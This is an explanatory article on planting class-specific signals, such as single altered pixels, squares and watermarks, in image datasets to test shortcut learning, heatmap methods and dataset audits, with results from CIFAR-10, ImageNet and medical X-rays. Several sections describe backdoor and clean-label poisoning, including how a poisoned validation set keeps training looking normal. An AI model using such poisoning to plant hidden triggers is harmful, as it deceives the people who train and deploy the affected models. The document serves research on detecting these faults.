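# Planted class-specific signals in image datasets as tests of models and dataset audits

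## What a planted class-specific signal is and how the data is split

A planted class-specific signal is a change that researchers deliberately make to the images of one category in a dataset, so that the change coincides with the category's label. It can be as small as one altered pixel or as large as a new background. The researchers train a model on the altered images, or give the images to reviewers who are unaware of the change, and measure whether this reveals the signal. Because they planted it, they know the right answer. The technique is part of the study of shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with the thing to be recognised, such as the green grass around a cow.

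### Images, labels and the three splits

An image classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed list. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton compiled CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for building classifiers, from small photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap, and neither the automobile class nor the truck class includes pickup trucks. A computer represents each image as a row of 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each of the 1,024 pixels.

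Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. The classifier assigns a probability to each of the ten labels, and training lowers a quantity called the loss, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct label. This formula doesn't require the classifier to use features such as wings or wheels. Shortcuts arise because using any pattern of pixel values that goes with the label will lower the loss.

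A classifier can also memorise the images it trains on, so researchers hold some back and divide the data into three sets. They fit the model's weights on the training set. After each pass through the training images (an epoch), they check accuracy on the validation set to decide when to stop and which version of the model to keep. Choosing the version with the best validation score makes that score slightly too high, so they use a separate test set only to measure the final model. CIFAR-10 comes with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class but no validation set. Its users split one off from the training images, which affects the design below.

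### The basic design

Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018), in *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, set the experiment up in a form that is easy to follow on CIFAR-10:

1. Choose a class, here airplane. This is the marked class.
2. Choose a change. They picked one location at random and set the blue value there to 0, which alters one number in 3,072, or about 0.03 percent of the image. The location then stays the same for every image they alter.
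3. Make the change in every airplane image in the training and validation sets. The labels stay as they were, and so do the other nine classes.
4. Leave the airplanes in the test set alone.

The untouched test images form the clean test set. The researchers can also build a marked test set by adding the same pixel to test images of another class, frogs in their example, to see whether the predictions change to "airplane".

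| Set | Airplane images | Frog images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | with the signal | clean |
| Validation | with the signal | clean |
| Clean test set | clean | clean |
| Marked test set | not used | with the signal |

Let *m*(*x*) be the image *x* after the change and *A* the marked class. The training and validation sets contain *m*(*x*) for images labeled *A* and *x* for all others. The clean test set contains only unchanged images, and the marked test set contains *m*(*x*) for images whose true label is not *A*.

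Alberti and colleagues wanted a model trained on such a dataset to meet three conditions. Its accuracy on the marked class during training and validation should be about as good as with unaltered data. It should often classify marked images of the other class as airplanes, and it should often misclassify clean airplanes in the test set.

The validation images must carry the signal too so that training looks normal. If they did not, a model that relied on the pixel would do well on the training airplanes and badly on the validation airplanes. With ten classes of equal size, overall validation accuracy could drop by as much as ten percentage points, and accuracy on airplanes alone could fall to zero. Anyone monitoring these accuracies would see the drop during training.

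A clean validation set would also affect which version of the model the experimenter keeps. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) point out in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* that people keep the version with the best validation accuracy, even when they suspect nothing. Clean validation images would therefore favour the version that relied least on the pixel, and the experimenter would study a weaker case than intended.

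Altering both sets also matches how people receive data. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) describes a user who obtains an altered dataset, splits it into training and validation parts, sees a good validation score and, having no clean images for comparison, concludes that nothing is wrong. With CIFAR-10, if researchers alter the training images before splitting them, the validation set also contains the signal. An accidental watermark in a natural dataset would also appear in both parts, and usually in the test images as well, whereas researchers who plant a signal can keep a clean test set.

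### Why researchers plant a signal

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of X-ray images from a general hospital and a cancer centre, where the cancer centre puts a small timestamp in the corner of its images. Most cancer cases come from the centre, so a model can classify many images correctly by detecting the timestamp. Anyone who suspects this can compare the model's predictions on the same image with and without the timestamp. But nobody can list every such artefact beforehand, so people use methods that are supposed to reveal what a model relies on without anyone having to suspect a particular artefact first.

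The best-known of these methods produce a heatmap (also called a saliency map or feature attribution), which scores each pixel by its supposed importance to a prediction. Others produce a concept score, which measures how strongly a model's internal activations or predictions depend on a named property, such as "ruler present". Somebody has to name the property first, which seriously limits concept scores when the fault is unknown. Both kinds of method are model audits because they examine a trained model. A dataset audit examines the images, labels and recorded attributes themselves, sometimes with the help of a model trained only for the audit. That model is separate from the task model, which is the classifier trained for the actual job.

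If a heatmap for the X-ray model shows nothing odd, the model may rely on nothing odd, or the heatmap may have missed something. We can't tell which on a natural dataset, because the shortcuts that such methods ought to find are, as Zhou and colleagues put it, "by definition, unknown". *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) also attributes the difficulty of grading these methods to the lack of a known answer. A planted signal provides one.

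A method that raised an alarm about every model would find every planted signal, so researchers test methods on two kinds of case. A positive control is a case where the method should report a signal, and it checks that the method does. A negative control is a case where the method should report none, and it is used to count false alarms. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) use two models as controls: a "spurious" one that depends on a planted signal and a "normal" one that does not. They give both models images that contain the signal. If the two sets of explanations look alike, a user of the method could easily conclude, wrongly, that the normal model also depends on the signal.

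Negative controls are hard to find. Unaltered CIFAR-10 may contain shortcuts that nobody has noticed, so an alarm about it is not necessarily false. Adebayo and colleagues therefore call a model normal only with respect to the signals they tested, without claiming that it has no faults.

Experiments with planted signals need to measure separately whether the model uses the signal, whether a method finds it, and whether the method also reports signals where there are none. Planting a signal guarantees only that it is in the data, so the model's use of it has to be checked. A model trained on the stamped X-rays could in principle rely on genuine medical features alone. A heatmap that did not highlight the timestamp would then be correct, but a dataset audit that failed to mention the timestamp would still have missed something.

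### Choices in designing the signal

A planted signal can be local, occupying a small part of the image, or spread out. Adebayo and colleagues use a local signal when they paste a hospital tag onto hand radiographs of children who have not reached puberty, in a task where the model estimates bone age. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), the signal is the whole background, which the experimenters replace in every training image with a scene assigned to the image's class. A small signal is convenient for grading heatmaps, since the experimenter knows exactly which pixels the heatmap should highlight.

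Planted signals vary in visibility. The hospital tag is easy to see, while the slight background blur that Adebayo and colleagues include as their non-visible signal is hard to notice. Zhou and colleagues create different degrees of visibility by varying a watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels while keeping the region where it may appear the same.

The dose is the share of the marked class's training images that carry the signal. In the airplane example it is 100 percent. Alberti and colleagues also raise the possibility of altering only half of a class, which would give a model clean examples to learn from as well. At any dose below 100 percent, a model that relied on the signal alone would misclassify the class's unmarked training images.

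A planted signal can appear in a fixed position for each class or in a position that varies between images. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) includes both kinds. In a set of fox and cat photographs, every fox image has a square in the top left corner and every cat image has one in the top right, so the square's position reveals the label. In a set of bird photographs, the square is placed at random, but its colour reveals the label because it is green for one species and red for the other. A reviewer who looked only for marks in a fixed position would catch the first kind and could miss the second.

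Experiments also differ in how many classes they mark. The fox and cat experiment marks both of its classes, whereas the airplane design marks one of ten. When a dataset has two classes and only one is marked, a model can use the watermark's absence to predict the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the watermark region as relevant for both classes when they grade a heatmap.

Some designers try to make their signals resemble features of ordinary images, as Zhou and colleagues do with five alterations. Blurred edges could come from a moving camera, a dimmed centre from the time of day, shifted colours from a faulty conversion between colour formats, and random pixels from lossy compression. The fifth alteration, a watermark, imitates the text that photographers and organisations put on their pictures. A single pixel with its blue value set to zero has no such counterpart, but it is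 easy to add and exact, and it shows how small a signal can be.

### Wrong labels, backdoors and owners' marks

Other practices also alter training data, and some of them produce images that look just like those in a planted-signal experiment.

Wrong labels are the easiest fault to distinguish from a planted signal. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines label flipping as an attack in which an adversary supplies training examples with incorrect labels. In the basic planted-signal design, every label remains true, because an airplane with one odd pixel is still an airplane. Methods for finding mislabelled images are therefore designed for a different fault, as Alberti and colleagues note about existing defences. The distinction is slightly less clear when an experimenter wants to force the model to use the signal. Zhou and colleagues first reassign labels at random, to make the real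 content of the images less useful, and then add a signal that matches the new labels.

A backdoor is a signal that someone means to exploit later. The attacker plants a pattern, called the trigger, during training, then includes it in an input to the finished model to get a chosen wrong answer. In the original version, which NIST traces to a 2017 attack called BadNets, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to the target class. Later "clean-label" versions leave the labels alone, so the altered images can be identical to those in a planted-signal experiment. The two still differ in purpose and therefore in what counts as success. Alberti and colleagues present their pixel as a backdoor, but they note that a real attacker would not want clean airplanes to go unrecognised, because such failures make discovery more likely. Those failures are useful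 evidence for a researcher who studies shortcuts.

An owner's mark is a signal meant to prove that someone used a dataset. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) add a faint, class-specific pattern to images without changing the labels, and later run a statistical test for traces of it in a suspect model. They argue that a class-specific pattern leaves a trace because it helps the model predict the label, whereas training ignores an ordinary watermark that only identifies a single picture. They want the trained model's accuracy to stay essentially the same, while a tester often wants a model that relies heavily on the signal. Owners and testers use many of the same patterns. *SoK* (2024), a survey of ways to audit models for copied datasets, mentions a square of pixels, scattered random pixels and a Hello Kitty picture blended into the photographs.

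One alteration can serve two purposes in the same work. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) change a single pixel in every CIFAR-10 image, with one position and one colour for each class. For each class they search 8,192 candidates (1,024 positions times eight extreme colours) and keep the one that differs most, and most consistently, from the original images at that position. Their first purpose is to let people protect photographs by altering them this way before publication, so that anyone who trained on them without permission would get a poor model. Their second is to test how well a model resists shortcuts, for which they offer CIFAR-10-S, a dataset that combines the pixel with faint noise over the whole image.

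## How a classifier trained on the altered images performs on test data

A classifier that relies on a planted signal should misclassify clean test images of the marked class, because they lack the feature it learned. It should also assign test images of other classes to the marked class when they carry the signal. Both error rates depend on the network, the dose and the contents of the test set.

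### One altered pixel in one class

Alberti and colleagues measured both errors in 2018, in an early description of the design. In their CIFAR-10 results, the marked class (A) is airplanes and the class that carries the pixel only at test time (B) is automobiles, although their illustration uses frogs for B. They repeated the experiment on SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a set of about 73,000 training and 26,000 test images of single digits from Google Street View, also 32 × 32 pixels.

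They trained six networks for 20 epochs on each dataset. Four were well-known designs (AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121), and two were their own. BCNN is a small network with three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. SIRRN is a ResNet-18 adapted to 32 × 32 images instead of the usual 224 × 224.

They checked the outcome with a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Each cell gives the share of the row's images that the network puts in the column's class, so a perfect classifier has 100 percent in every cell on the diagonal. The matrix shows whether two of their three conditions hold. Marked images in row B should move to column A ("trigger strength"), and clean images in row A should move out of column A ("causality effectiveness"). The accuracy curves show whether the third condition holds, which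 is that accuracy looks normal during training and validation ("non obtrusiveness").

The table gives the percentage of class B test images that each network misclassified.

| Network | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, altered | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCNN | 28.7 | 87.2 | 12.9 | 91.4 |
| AlexNet | 11.1 | 83.7 | 5.5 | 97.0 |
| VGG-16 | 5.3 | 90.1 | 3.7 | 98.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 23.8 | 42.4 | 3.6 | 40.9 |
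| SIRRN | 4.7 | 74.1 | 3.9 | 89.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.6 | 60.7 | 2.6 | 68.1 |

Altering one of an image's 3,072 numbers was enough to make VGG-16 misclassify nine in ten automobiles. DenseNet-121, the deepest of the six networks and the most accurate on unaltered data, still misclassified most of them. ResNet-18 was affected least. Alberti and colleagues suspect that enlarging the small images to the size this network expects reduced its ordinary accuracy and made it less sensitive to the altered pixel. On SVHN, however, ResNet-18 was as accurate as the better networks on unaltered data and the pixel still had little effect on it, so poor general performance can't fully explain its low sensitivity.

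These percentages count all errors equally, whether the network classifies an automobile as a truck or an airplane. Only the confusion matrices show which wrong classes it predicted. The comparison also seems to change both the training data and the pixel in the test images. Testing a normally trained network on marked automobiles would separate the two effects. A single blue value is unlikely to change such a network's predictions much, but a larger signal might.

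In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then continued training with a 4 × 4 marker on the automobiles. Adding the marker to test images of the other nine classes changed 33.5 percent of this model's predictions, compared with 1.2 percent for a matching model that had never trained on the marker. Accuracy on automobiles without the marker fell to 48.3 percent, averaged over five runs, while the training loss kept falling. The model had learned to recognise automobiles before the marker was added, which may be why it still got almost half of them right.

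The researchers also tested whether the association between marker and label was responsible for these results. They trained the model a little further on a small batch of images. Half were clean automobiles, and half were images of other classes that carried the marker but kept their true labels. Accuracy on clean automobiles rose to 80.5 percent, and the share of predictions that the marker changed fell by 23.4 percentage points. When they instead used the same images without the marker, that share fell by only 8.7 points. Extra training alone helped somewhat, but most of the improvement came from examples that contradicted the association.

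### Why validation and overall accuracy looked normal

Alberti and colleagues plotted SIRRN's training and validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 after each epoch, and the curves for altered and unaltered data show no significant difference. The validation airplanes also carried the pixel, so a network that relied on it could do better than normal, but only slightly. If a normal network recognises 95 percent of airplanes, recognising all of them would raise accuracy over ten equally sized classes by half a percentage point, which is easy to miss on a curve that fluctuates between epochs.

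Zhang and colleagues also got misleadingly high validation accuracy with chest X-rays, which they selected but did not alter. Every X-ray of an enlarged heart was taken from front to back, and every normal one from back to front. Their model reached 97.9 percent accuracy on validation images with the same pattern, but accuracy fell to about 40 percent on test images with the pattern reversed.

A clean test set also lacks the link between the mark and its class, but overall accuracy can still look unremarkable. Suppose there are ten classes of equal size, each at 95 percent accuracy, and the marked class falls to zero while the others stay the same. Overall accuracy is then (9 × 95 + 0) / 10 = 85.5 percent. Someone who saw only this number could easily attribute it to a weaker network or too little training. The accuracies for each class make it clear that something is wrong with one of them.

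If the marked class makes up a share *s* of the test set and its accuracy falls from *a* to *b*, overall accuracy falls by *s*(*a* − *b*). This loss cannot exceed *s*, because *a* is at most 1 and *b* is at least 0. With a hundred classes of equal size, complete failure on one class lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) states the same limit for rare classes of sound recordings.

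Accuracy for a single class is noisier than overall accuracy because it is measured on fewer images, but for CIFAR-10 the noise is small. With 1,000 test images per class and an accuracy near 95 percent, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. A five-point drop in one class would be easy to detect, although it would lower overall accuracy by only half a point.

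The limit no longer applies when researchers mark every class. When Wu and colleagues marked each of CIFAR-10's ten classes with a different pixel, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images fell from 94.0 to 15.6 percent, not far above the 10 percent that guessing would give. Five other networks ended between 11.5 and 22.2 percent, so the damage is obvious even without per-class figures.

### Filtering, augmentation and larger images

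Alberti and colleagues list several things that could remove their signal or weaken it:

- A median filter replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood, so a lone odd value vanishes. Smoothing the images might help as well.
- JPEG and similar formats round off fine detail when they compress an image, and could erase the pixel.
- Average pooling, a step in some networks that merges neighbouring values into their mean, would remove it inside the network.
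- Data augmentation, which randomly shifts, flips or distorts the training images, would make the pixel less consistent.
- In larger images a single pixel may be too little. Rough trials on part of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, suggested that more pixels would be necessary.

They also concede that an attentive person could spot the pixel, and that a picture of the regions the network attends to might reveal it. They expected most of these limits but had not tested them.

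The random crops and flips in Wu and colleagues' standard training did not protect the network, but two stronger kinds of augmentation they later tested helped. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, brought clean accuracy back to 61.7 percent, and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions, brought it to 71.2 percent. The two together reached 79.7 percent, still about 15 points below training on unaltered data. Adding a second pixel per class reduced accuracy with RandAugment to 46.5 percent.

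Image size was less of an obstacle than the early trials suggested. On 100 ImageNet classes at 224 × 224 pixels, altering one of the 50,176 pixels in each training image lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 76.2 to 9.7 percent. The choice of pixel probably explains much of the difference from the early trials. Alberti and colleagues picked theirs at random, whereas Wu and colleagues searched for the one that stood out most. Wu's group also marked every class, so a model could classify the whole training set from the altered pixels alone.

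The ranking of networks also changed. DenseNet-121 was among the more resistant networks when one class carried a random pixel, but it had the lowest clean accuracy of the six networks Wu and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10 with a pixel in every class. They trained for 200 epochs instead of 20, which could also have contributed to the change. A network's resistance in one experiment is therefore poor evidence that it resists planted signals in general.

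### How the errors grow with the dose

All the planted signals described so far had a dose of 100 percent. Two experiments from 2025 varied the dose, and each used an attribution method to try to locate the signal.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) used the dog, ship and automobile images from CIFAR-10 and added a coloured square to the lower right corner of some of the dog images. They varied the share of dog images with the square across 17 levels, from 0 to 100 percent, and trained a small network from scratch at each level. They measured each network's accuracy on dogs without the square and on ships with it.

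Both accuracies fell as the dose rose. The network soon began to classify patched ships as dogs, but it still recognised unpatched dogs until nearly all the training dogs had the square. No training ship has the square, so the network has no examples from which to learn that a ship with a square is still a ship. At a dose of 50 percent, though, it still has to learn what a dog looks like, because half the training dogs have no square.

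Their attribution method looks for the cause of an error in the training images. For a misclassified test image it proceeds in two steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, both for the test image and for each training image. The gradient is the list of numbers that says how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. The cosine of the angle between two gradients gives a score from −1 to 1. A negative score means that a small training step on the training image would make the loss on the test image worse, so the training image counts as harmful.
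2. Compute how the score would change with each pixel of the harmful training image. This yields a heatmap of the training image instead of the test image.

At each dose, Bacha and George took five patched ship images and found the ten most harmful training images for each. They then measured what share of the top 10 percent of pixels in each heatmap lay inside the square. This share rose with the dose, and they conclude that the method locates the shortcut more clearly as the network relies on it more.

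The result fits that conclusion, but the rise could have another source. At a higher dose, more dog images have a square, so even a random selection of them would include more squares for a heatmap to highlight. Comparing the result with randomly chosen patched dog images would show how much the ranking contributes. Five test images per dose is also a small sample.

In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras in ImageNet photographs. They put watermarks on a varying share of the zebra images. The watermarks had different text and could appear in any corner, but their colour and size stayed the same. They tested each network on clean and watermarked versions of the test images.

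Accuracy stayed fairly stable up to a dose of about 25 percent, where it differed by 3.6 percentage points between the clean and watermarked versions of the test set. At full dose the gap reached 50 points, because the network classified every image with a watermark as a zebra and every image without one as a horse. Its accuracy was 100 percent on the watermarked version and 50 percent on the clean one. With two classes of equal size, misclassifying images from only one class can lower accuracy by at most 50 points.

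Perfect accuracy on the watermarked version is possible only if the horses in it had no watermark. The experiment therefore compared zebras with and without the watermark, but it did not test watermarked horses, which would have been the counterpart to the patched ships. At a low dose, a watermark adds little for a network that recognises zebras by their stripes, so comparing zebras would show little difference even if the network had learned to associate the watermark with them. Testing watermarked horses might well have revealed that association at a lower dose.

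Hinns and Martens did see the watermark earlier in their heatmaps. Reading hundreds of heatmaps by eye is impractical, so they summarised them by named parts of the image. A second model outlined twelve kinds of region, such as eyes, mane, hooves and watermark. They scored each region by the absolute value of its average heatmap value, ranked the regions within each image, and averaged the ranks over the watermarked test set. The watermark stood out from a dose of about 15 percent. Between 25 percent and full dose, its average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the accuracy gap grew more than tenfold. The eyes still ranked high in networks that had learned the watermark, so the shortcut had not simply replaced the real features.

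The summary works even when the watermark's position varies, because it groups pixels by what they show rather than where they are. But the researchers had put "watermark" on the list of regions. Someone who did not suspect a watermark might have left it off, and the summary would then have had no row for it. The experiment therefore shows that heatmaps can confirm a suspected signal at a dose where the clean and watermarked accuracies barely differ, but not that they would have led anyone to suspect it.

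### Clean, evenly marked and outside test sets

A test set can also contain the signal equally often in every class, so that the signal no longer helps predict the label. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, compared such a test set with a clean one and with images from an outside source. They used CheXpert for detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and ISIC 2017 for distinguishing malignant from benign skin lesions. They planted one of three signals in the training images: faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place. The outside test images came from MIMIC, a chest X-ray collection from another institution, and Fitzpatrick17k, another set of skin images.

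The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training when every diseased training image, and no healthy one, carried the signal. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1.

| Training data | Evenly marked test set | Clean test set | Outside test set |
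|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, noise | 0.489 | 0.491 | 0.461 |
| Chest, fixed square | 0.533 | 0.599 | 0.548 |
| Chest, moving square | 0.554 | 0.704 | 0.688 |
| Chest, no signal | 0.709 to 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.737 |
| Skin, noise | 0.521 | 0.498 | 0.645 |
| Skin, fixed square | 0.600 | 0.672 | 0.557 |
| Skin, moving square | 0.612 | 0.745 | 0.556 |
| Skin, no signal | 0.749 to 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.677 |

Boland and colleagues observe that their models did better on clean images than on evenly marked ones. They take this as support for the idea that a model can learn real features of the disease and still rely more on the shortcut when it is available. The results fit this observation for the squares but not for the noise, where the models with ordinary training were close to guessing on both test sets. The researchers were also developing a remedy in which a second network, trained on a small set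 of clean images, guides the main one. With this remedy, the observation holds for noise on chest X-rays, where the AUC was 0.689 on the evenly marked test set and 0.741 on the clean one. It does not hold for noise on skin images, where the AUC was 0.775 on the evenly marked set and 0.767 on the clean one.

A short calculation shows why the squares do more damage when they are spread evenly. Suppose that half the images of each class have a square and that the model scores every image with a square above every image without one. Now draw one diseased and one healthy image:

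- In a quarter of the draws only the diseased image has a square, and the model ranks the pair correctly.
- In another quarter only the healthy image has one, and the model ranks the pair wrongly.
- In the remaining half both have a square or neither does. The square can't decide the ranking, and the model is right about as often as on clean images, with probability *a*.

The expected AUC is therefore 1/4 + *a*/2. For skin lesions with a moving square, *a* is 0.745 and the formula gives 0.62, close to the measured 0.612. With a fixed square, the formula gives 0.59 and the measured AUC is 0.600. The fit is worse for chest X-rays with a moving square (0.60 predicted, 0.554 measured), but the pattern is what one would expect if the models rank images first by the square and then by the disease.

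AUC can also hide the failure that a clean test set should expose. Boland and colleagues measured sensitivity, the share of diseased images that a model flags when it must give a yes or no answer. For chest X-rays with a moving square, sensitivity was 0.991 higher on diseased images with the square than on those without it, so the model missed almost every collapsed lung without a square. Yet its AUC on clean images was 0.704, only 0.05 below that of the model trained without squares. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can score every clean image low enough to call it healthy and still rank the diseased ones somewhat higher. Measuring accuracy or sensitivity at the threshold that people will use in practice would reveal the problem.

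The same gap in sensitivity shrank as the researchers weakened the link between signal and label. For a fixed square on chest X-rays, the gap was 1.000 when the link was perfect, 0.912 at a strength of 95 percent, 0.735 at 85 percent and 0.387 at 75 percent. Unlike in the airplane experiment, the validation images were evenly marked, so stopping training when the validation loss no longer improved should have favoured versions that relied less on the signal. The models trained with a perfect link still relied heavily on the signal.

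Results on outside images are harder to interpret because these images lack the planted square but also differ in equipment, patients and much else. Even the skin model trained without any signal fell from 0.811 on clean ISIC images to 0.677 on Fitzpatrick17k. The models trained with squares scored about 0.56 there, and the squares could account only for the difference between that score and 0.677. The noise model did better on the outside skin images (0.645) than on clean ones from its own dataset (0.498), for no obvious reason. An outside test set is useful for judging whether a model will work elsewhere, but a poor score on it does not identify a particular signal as the cause.

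### When a clean test set is not enough

Testing on clean images reveals the alteration when almost every training image of the marked class carried the signal and someone checks the accuracy of each class. At low doses, clean test accuracy may not reveal it. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added small shapes or random patterns to between 1 and 1,000 training images of one CIFAR-10 class, or 0.02 to 20 percent of that class. Accuracy on clean test images stayed between 87.6 and 89.3 percent across all their models, including those trained on unaltered data.

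That is overall accuracy, so by the earlier arithmetic a difference of 1.7 points could conceal a 17-point drop in the marked class. A drop that large seems unlikely at these doses, given how long the network in the dog experiment continued to recognise unpatched dogs. The marked class's accuracy on clean images probably fell very little.

When Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test images of all the other classes, accuracy fell noticeably once about 10 to 100 training images had carried it, a dose of 0.2 to 2 percent. A more sensitive measure, based on the predicted probability of the marked class, rose after only one to three marked training images for the strongest random pattern. Some patterns also lowered accuracy in models that had never trained on them, because they damaged the image. Tests on marked images therefore need the control that Zhang and colleagues used, a normally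 trained model tested on the same images.

A signal can affect a classifier's predictions even when it appears in only a few training images and no pixels have been edited. Yang and colleagues used photographs labeled with both the object and its setting, such as autumn or water. They removed one setting from the training data, put back a few images of a single class in that setting, and tested the model on images of other classes in the same setting. In five of nine trials, adding ten such training images significantly increased the number of test images that the model assigned to the class of the added images.

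In that experiment, the settings already had labels, so the researchers could collect the right test images. Nobody can build a marked test set for an unknown signal, because they would have to know what the signal is to add it to other images. The person who planted a rare signal can easily measure its effect, but to a user of the same dataset who has only clean test images, the model may appear to work normally.

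## Checking that the model relies on the planted signal

A network may ignore a planted signal, as with the timestamp on the X-rays. If it does, a model audit that reports nothing is correct, but an experimenter who assumed without checking that the network used the signal would count the result as a miss.

Networks sometimes fail to use a planted signal that predicts the class well. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) added faint noise to the training images of CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. The noise differed enough between classes that a simple linear classifier could have predicted the label from it. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on these images with the usual random crops and flips reached high accuracy on clean test images, so it must have learned to recognize the real objects.

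Researchers can either measure how much the trained model relies on the signal or change the labels so that no model can do well without it.

### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues measure reliance with a spurious score. Let *f*(*x*) be the class that the model predicts for image *x*, *m*(*x*) the same image with the signal added, and *A* the marked class. The score is a conditional probability:

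score = P( *f*(*m*(*x*)) = *A* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *A* )

One way to estimate how much a model relies on the planted signal is to add the signal to images that lack it and that the model does not assign to the marked class, then count how many predictions change to that class. Images already assigned to the marked class are excluded because their predictions can't change to it. Changes to any other class don't count, so a signal that only degrades the image and causes scattered errors won't raise the score much.

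They call a model "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 for one of their three signals (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background), and "normal" only if it scores below 0.1 for every signal in every class. The bone-age task has five age classes, so a normal model must have all fifteen scores below 0.1.

Suppose a bone-age model sees 200 untagged radiographs and assigns 40 of them to the pre-puberty class. The experimenter pastes the tag onto the other 160. If 144 of these predictions change to pre-puberty, the score is 144/160 = 0.90 and the model counts as spurious. If 8 change, the score is 0.05 and the model counts as normal for this tag and class. If 64 change, the score is 0.40 and the model counts as neither. With 160 images, the standard error of a score of 0.90 is about 0.024, so a model near a threshold could be misclassified by chance. Adebayo and colleagues trained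 five models with different random seeds for each condition and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of any one unusual run.

Yang and colleagues use the same name for a more sensitive measure. They count the test images for which adding the signal raises the predicted probability of the marked class by more than 1 divided by the number of classes. With ten classes, a rise from 0.05 to 0.20 counts, even if the model's answer stays the same. Their measure suits rare signals that have only begun to affect a model. Counting changed answers is better for choosing models to test audits on, since those models should depend heavily on the signal.

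A high score shows that the signal can override the rest of the image, but not that the model needs the signal to recognise the marked class. In the experiment with patched dogs described earlier, a network trained at a dose of 50 percent assigned patched ships to the dog class but still recognised dogs without a patch. Checking whether a model can recognise the class without the signal also requires measuring its accuracy on unmarked images of that class.

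Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, define reliance by this second kind of failure. They blend a small handwritten digit into the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 image. In one training set the digit is random, and in the other it nearly always matches the class. They train a network on each set, test both on images with random digits, and use the difference in error rates to measure shortcut learning. Unlike the spurious score, which measures the signal's power to change an answer, this difference measures how much the shortcut harms accuracy.

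### Making the signal necessary

Zhou and colleagues avoid the uncertainty by weakening everything else in the image that could predict the label. For a task with two classes, their procedure is:

1. Keep each image's original label with probability *r*, and otherwise switch it to the other class.
2. Plant the signal according to the new label, for instance by adding a watermark to every image whose new label is positive.
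3. Train the model on the new labels, and test it on images that have gone through the same two steps.

The test set in this procedure has to contain the planted signal because the researchers want to see whether the model can exceed the accuracy that the original image content allows.

A model that ignores the signal cannot have an expected accuracy above max(*r*, 1 − *r*), because the labels are switched at random and nothing in the original image shows which ones were switched. Such a model is right with probability *r* when it recovers the original label and 1 − *r* when it gives the opposite label. If it recovers the original label in a share *q* of cases, its expected accuracy is *qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*), which lies between *r* and 1 − *r*. A model whose expected accuracy is above the limit must therefore be using the signal.

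With more than two classes, a table gives the probability that each old label becomes each new label, and the table's largest entry replaces max(*r*, 1 − *r*).

On a finite test set, a model could pass the limit by luck. If *p*\* is the limit and the test set has *N* images, the probability of getting at least *k* right without the signal is at most

Σ C(*N*, *n*) (*p*\*)ⁿ (1 − *p*\*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ, summed from *n* = *k* to *N*,

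where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* images out of *N*. At *r* = 0.5, a model that ignores the signal is guessing. The probability that it gets at least 15 of 20 images right is 21,700/1,048,576, or about 0.02. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images for each pair of classes, and the probability of guessing at least 190 of them correctly is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

A model is more likely to pass by luck when *r* is high. At *r* = 0.9, a model that recognised the original classes perfectly but didn't use the signal would get at least 190 of 200 right about 0.8 percent of the time. Among a hundred such models, one would probably pass a 95 percent threshold.

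Zhou and colleagues applied the method to photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse. At *r* = 0.5 they trained 100 networks, each on images with one of five alterations, and 70 exceeded 95 percent test accuracy. The other 30 did not, although the signal was the only useful feature in their images. Zhou and colleagues graded heatmaps only for the 70 that did.

### When the absence of the signal is evidence

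A model can use the absence of a watermark to predict the unmarked class, so a heatmap that highlights the area where the watermark would be in an unmarked image may be correct. Scoring that heatmap as wrong could penalise an accurate explanation method.

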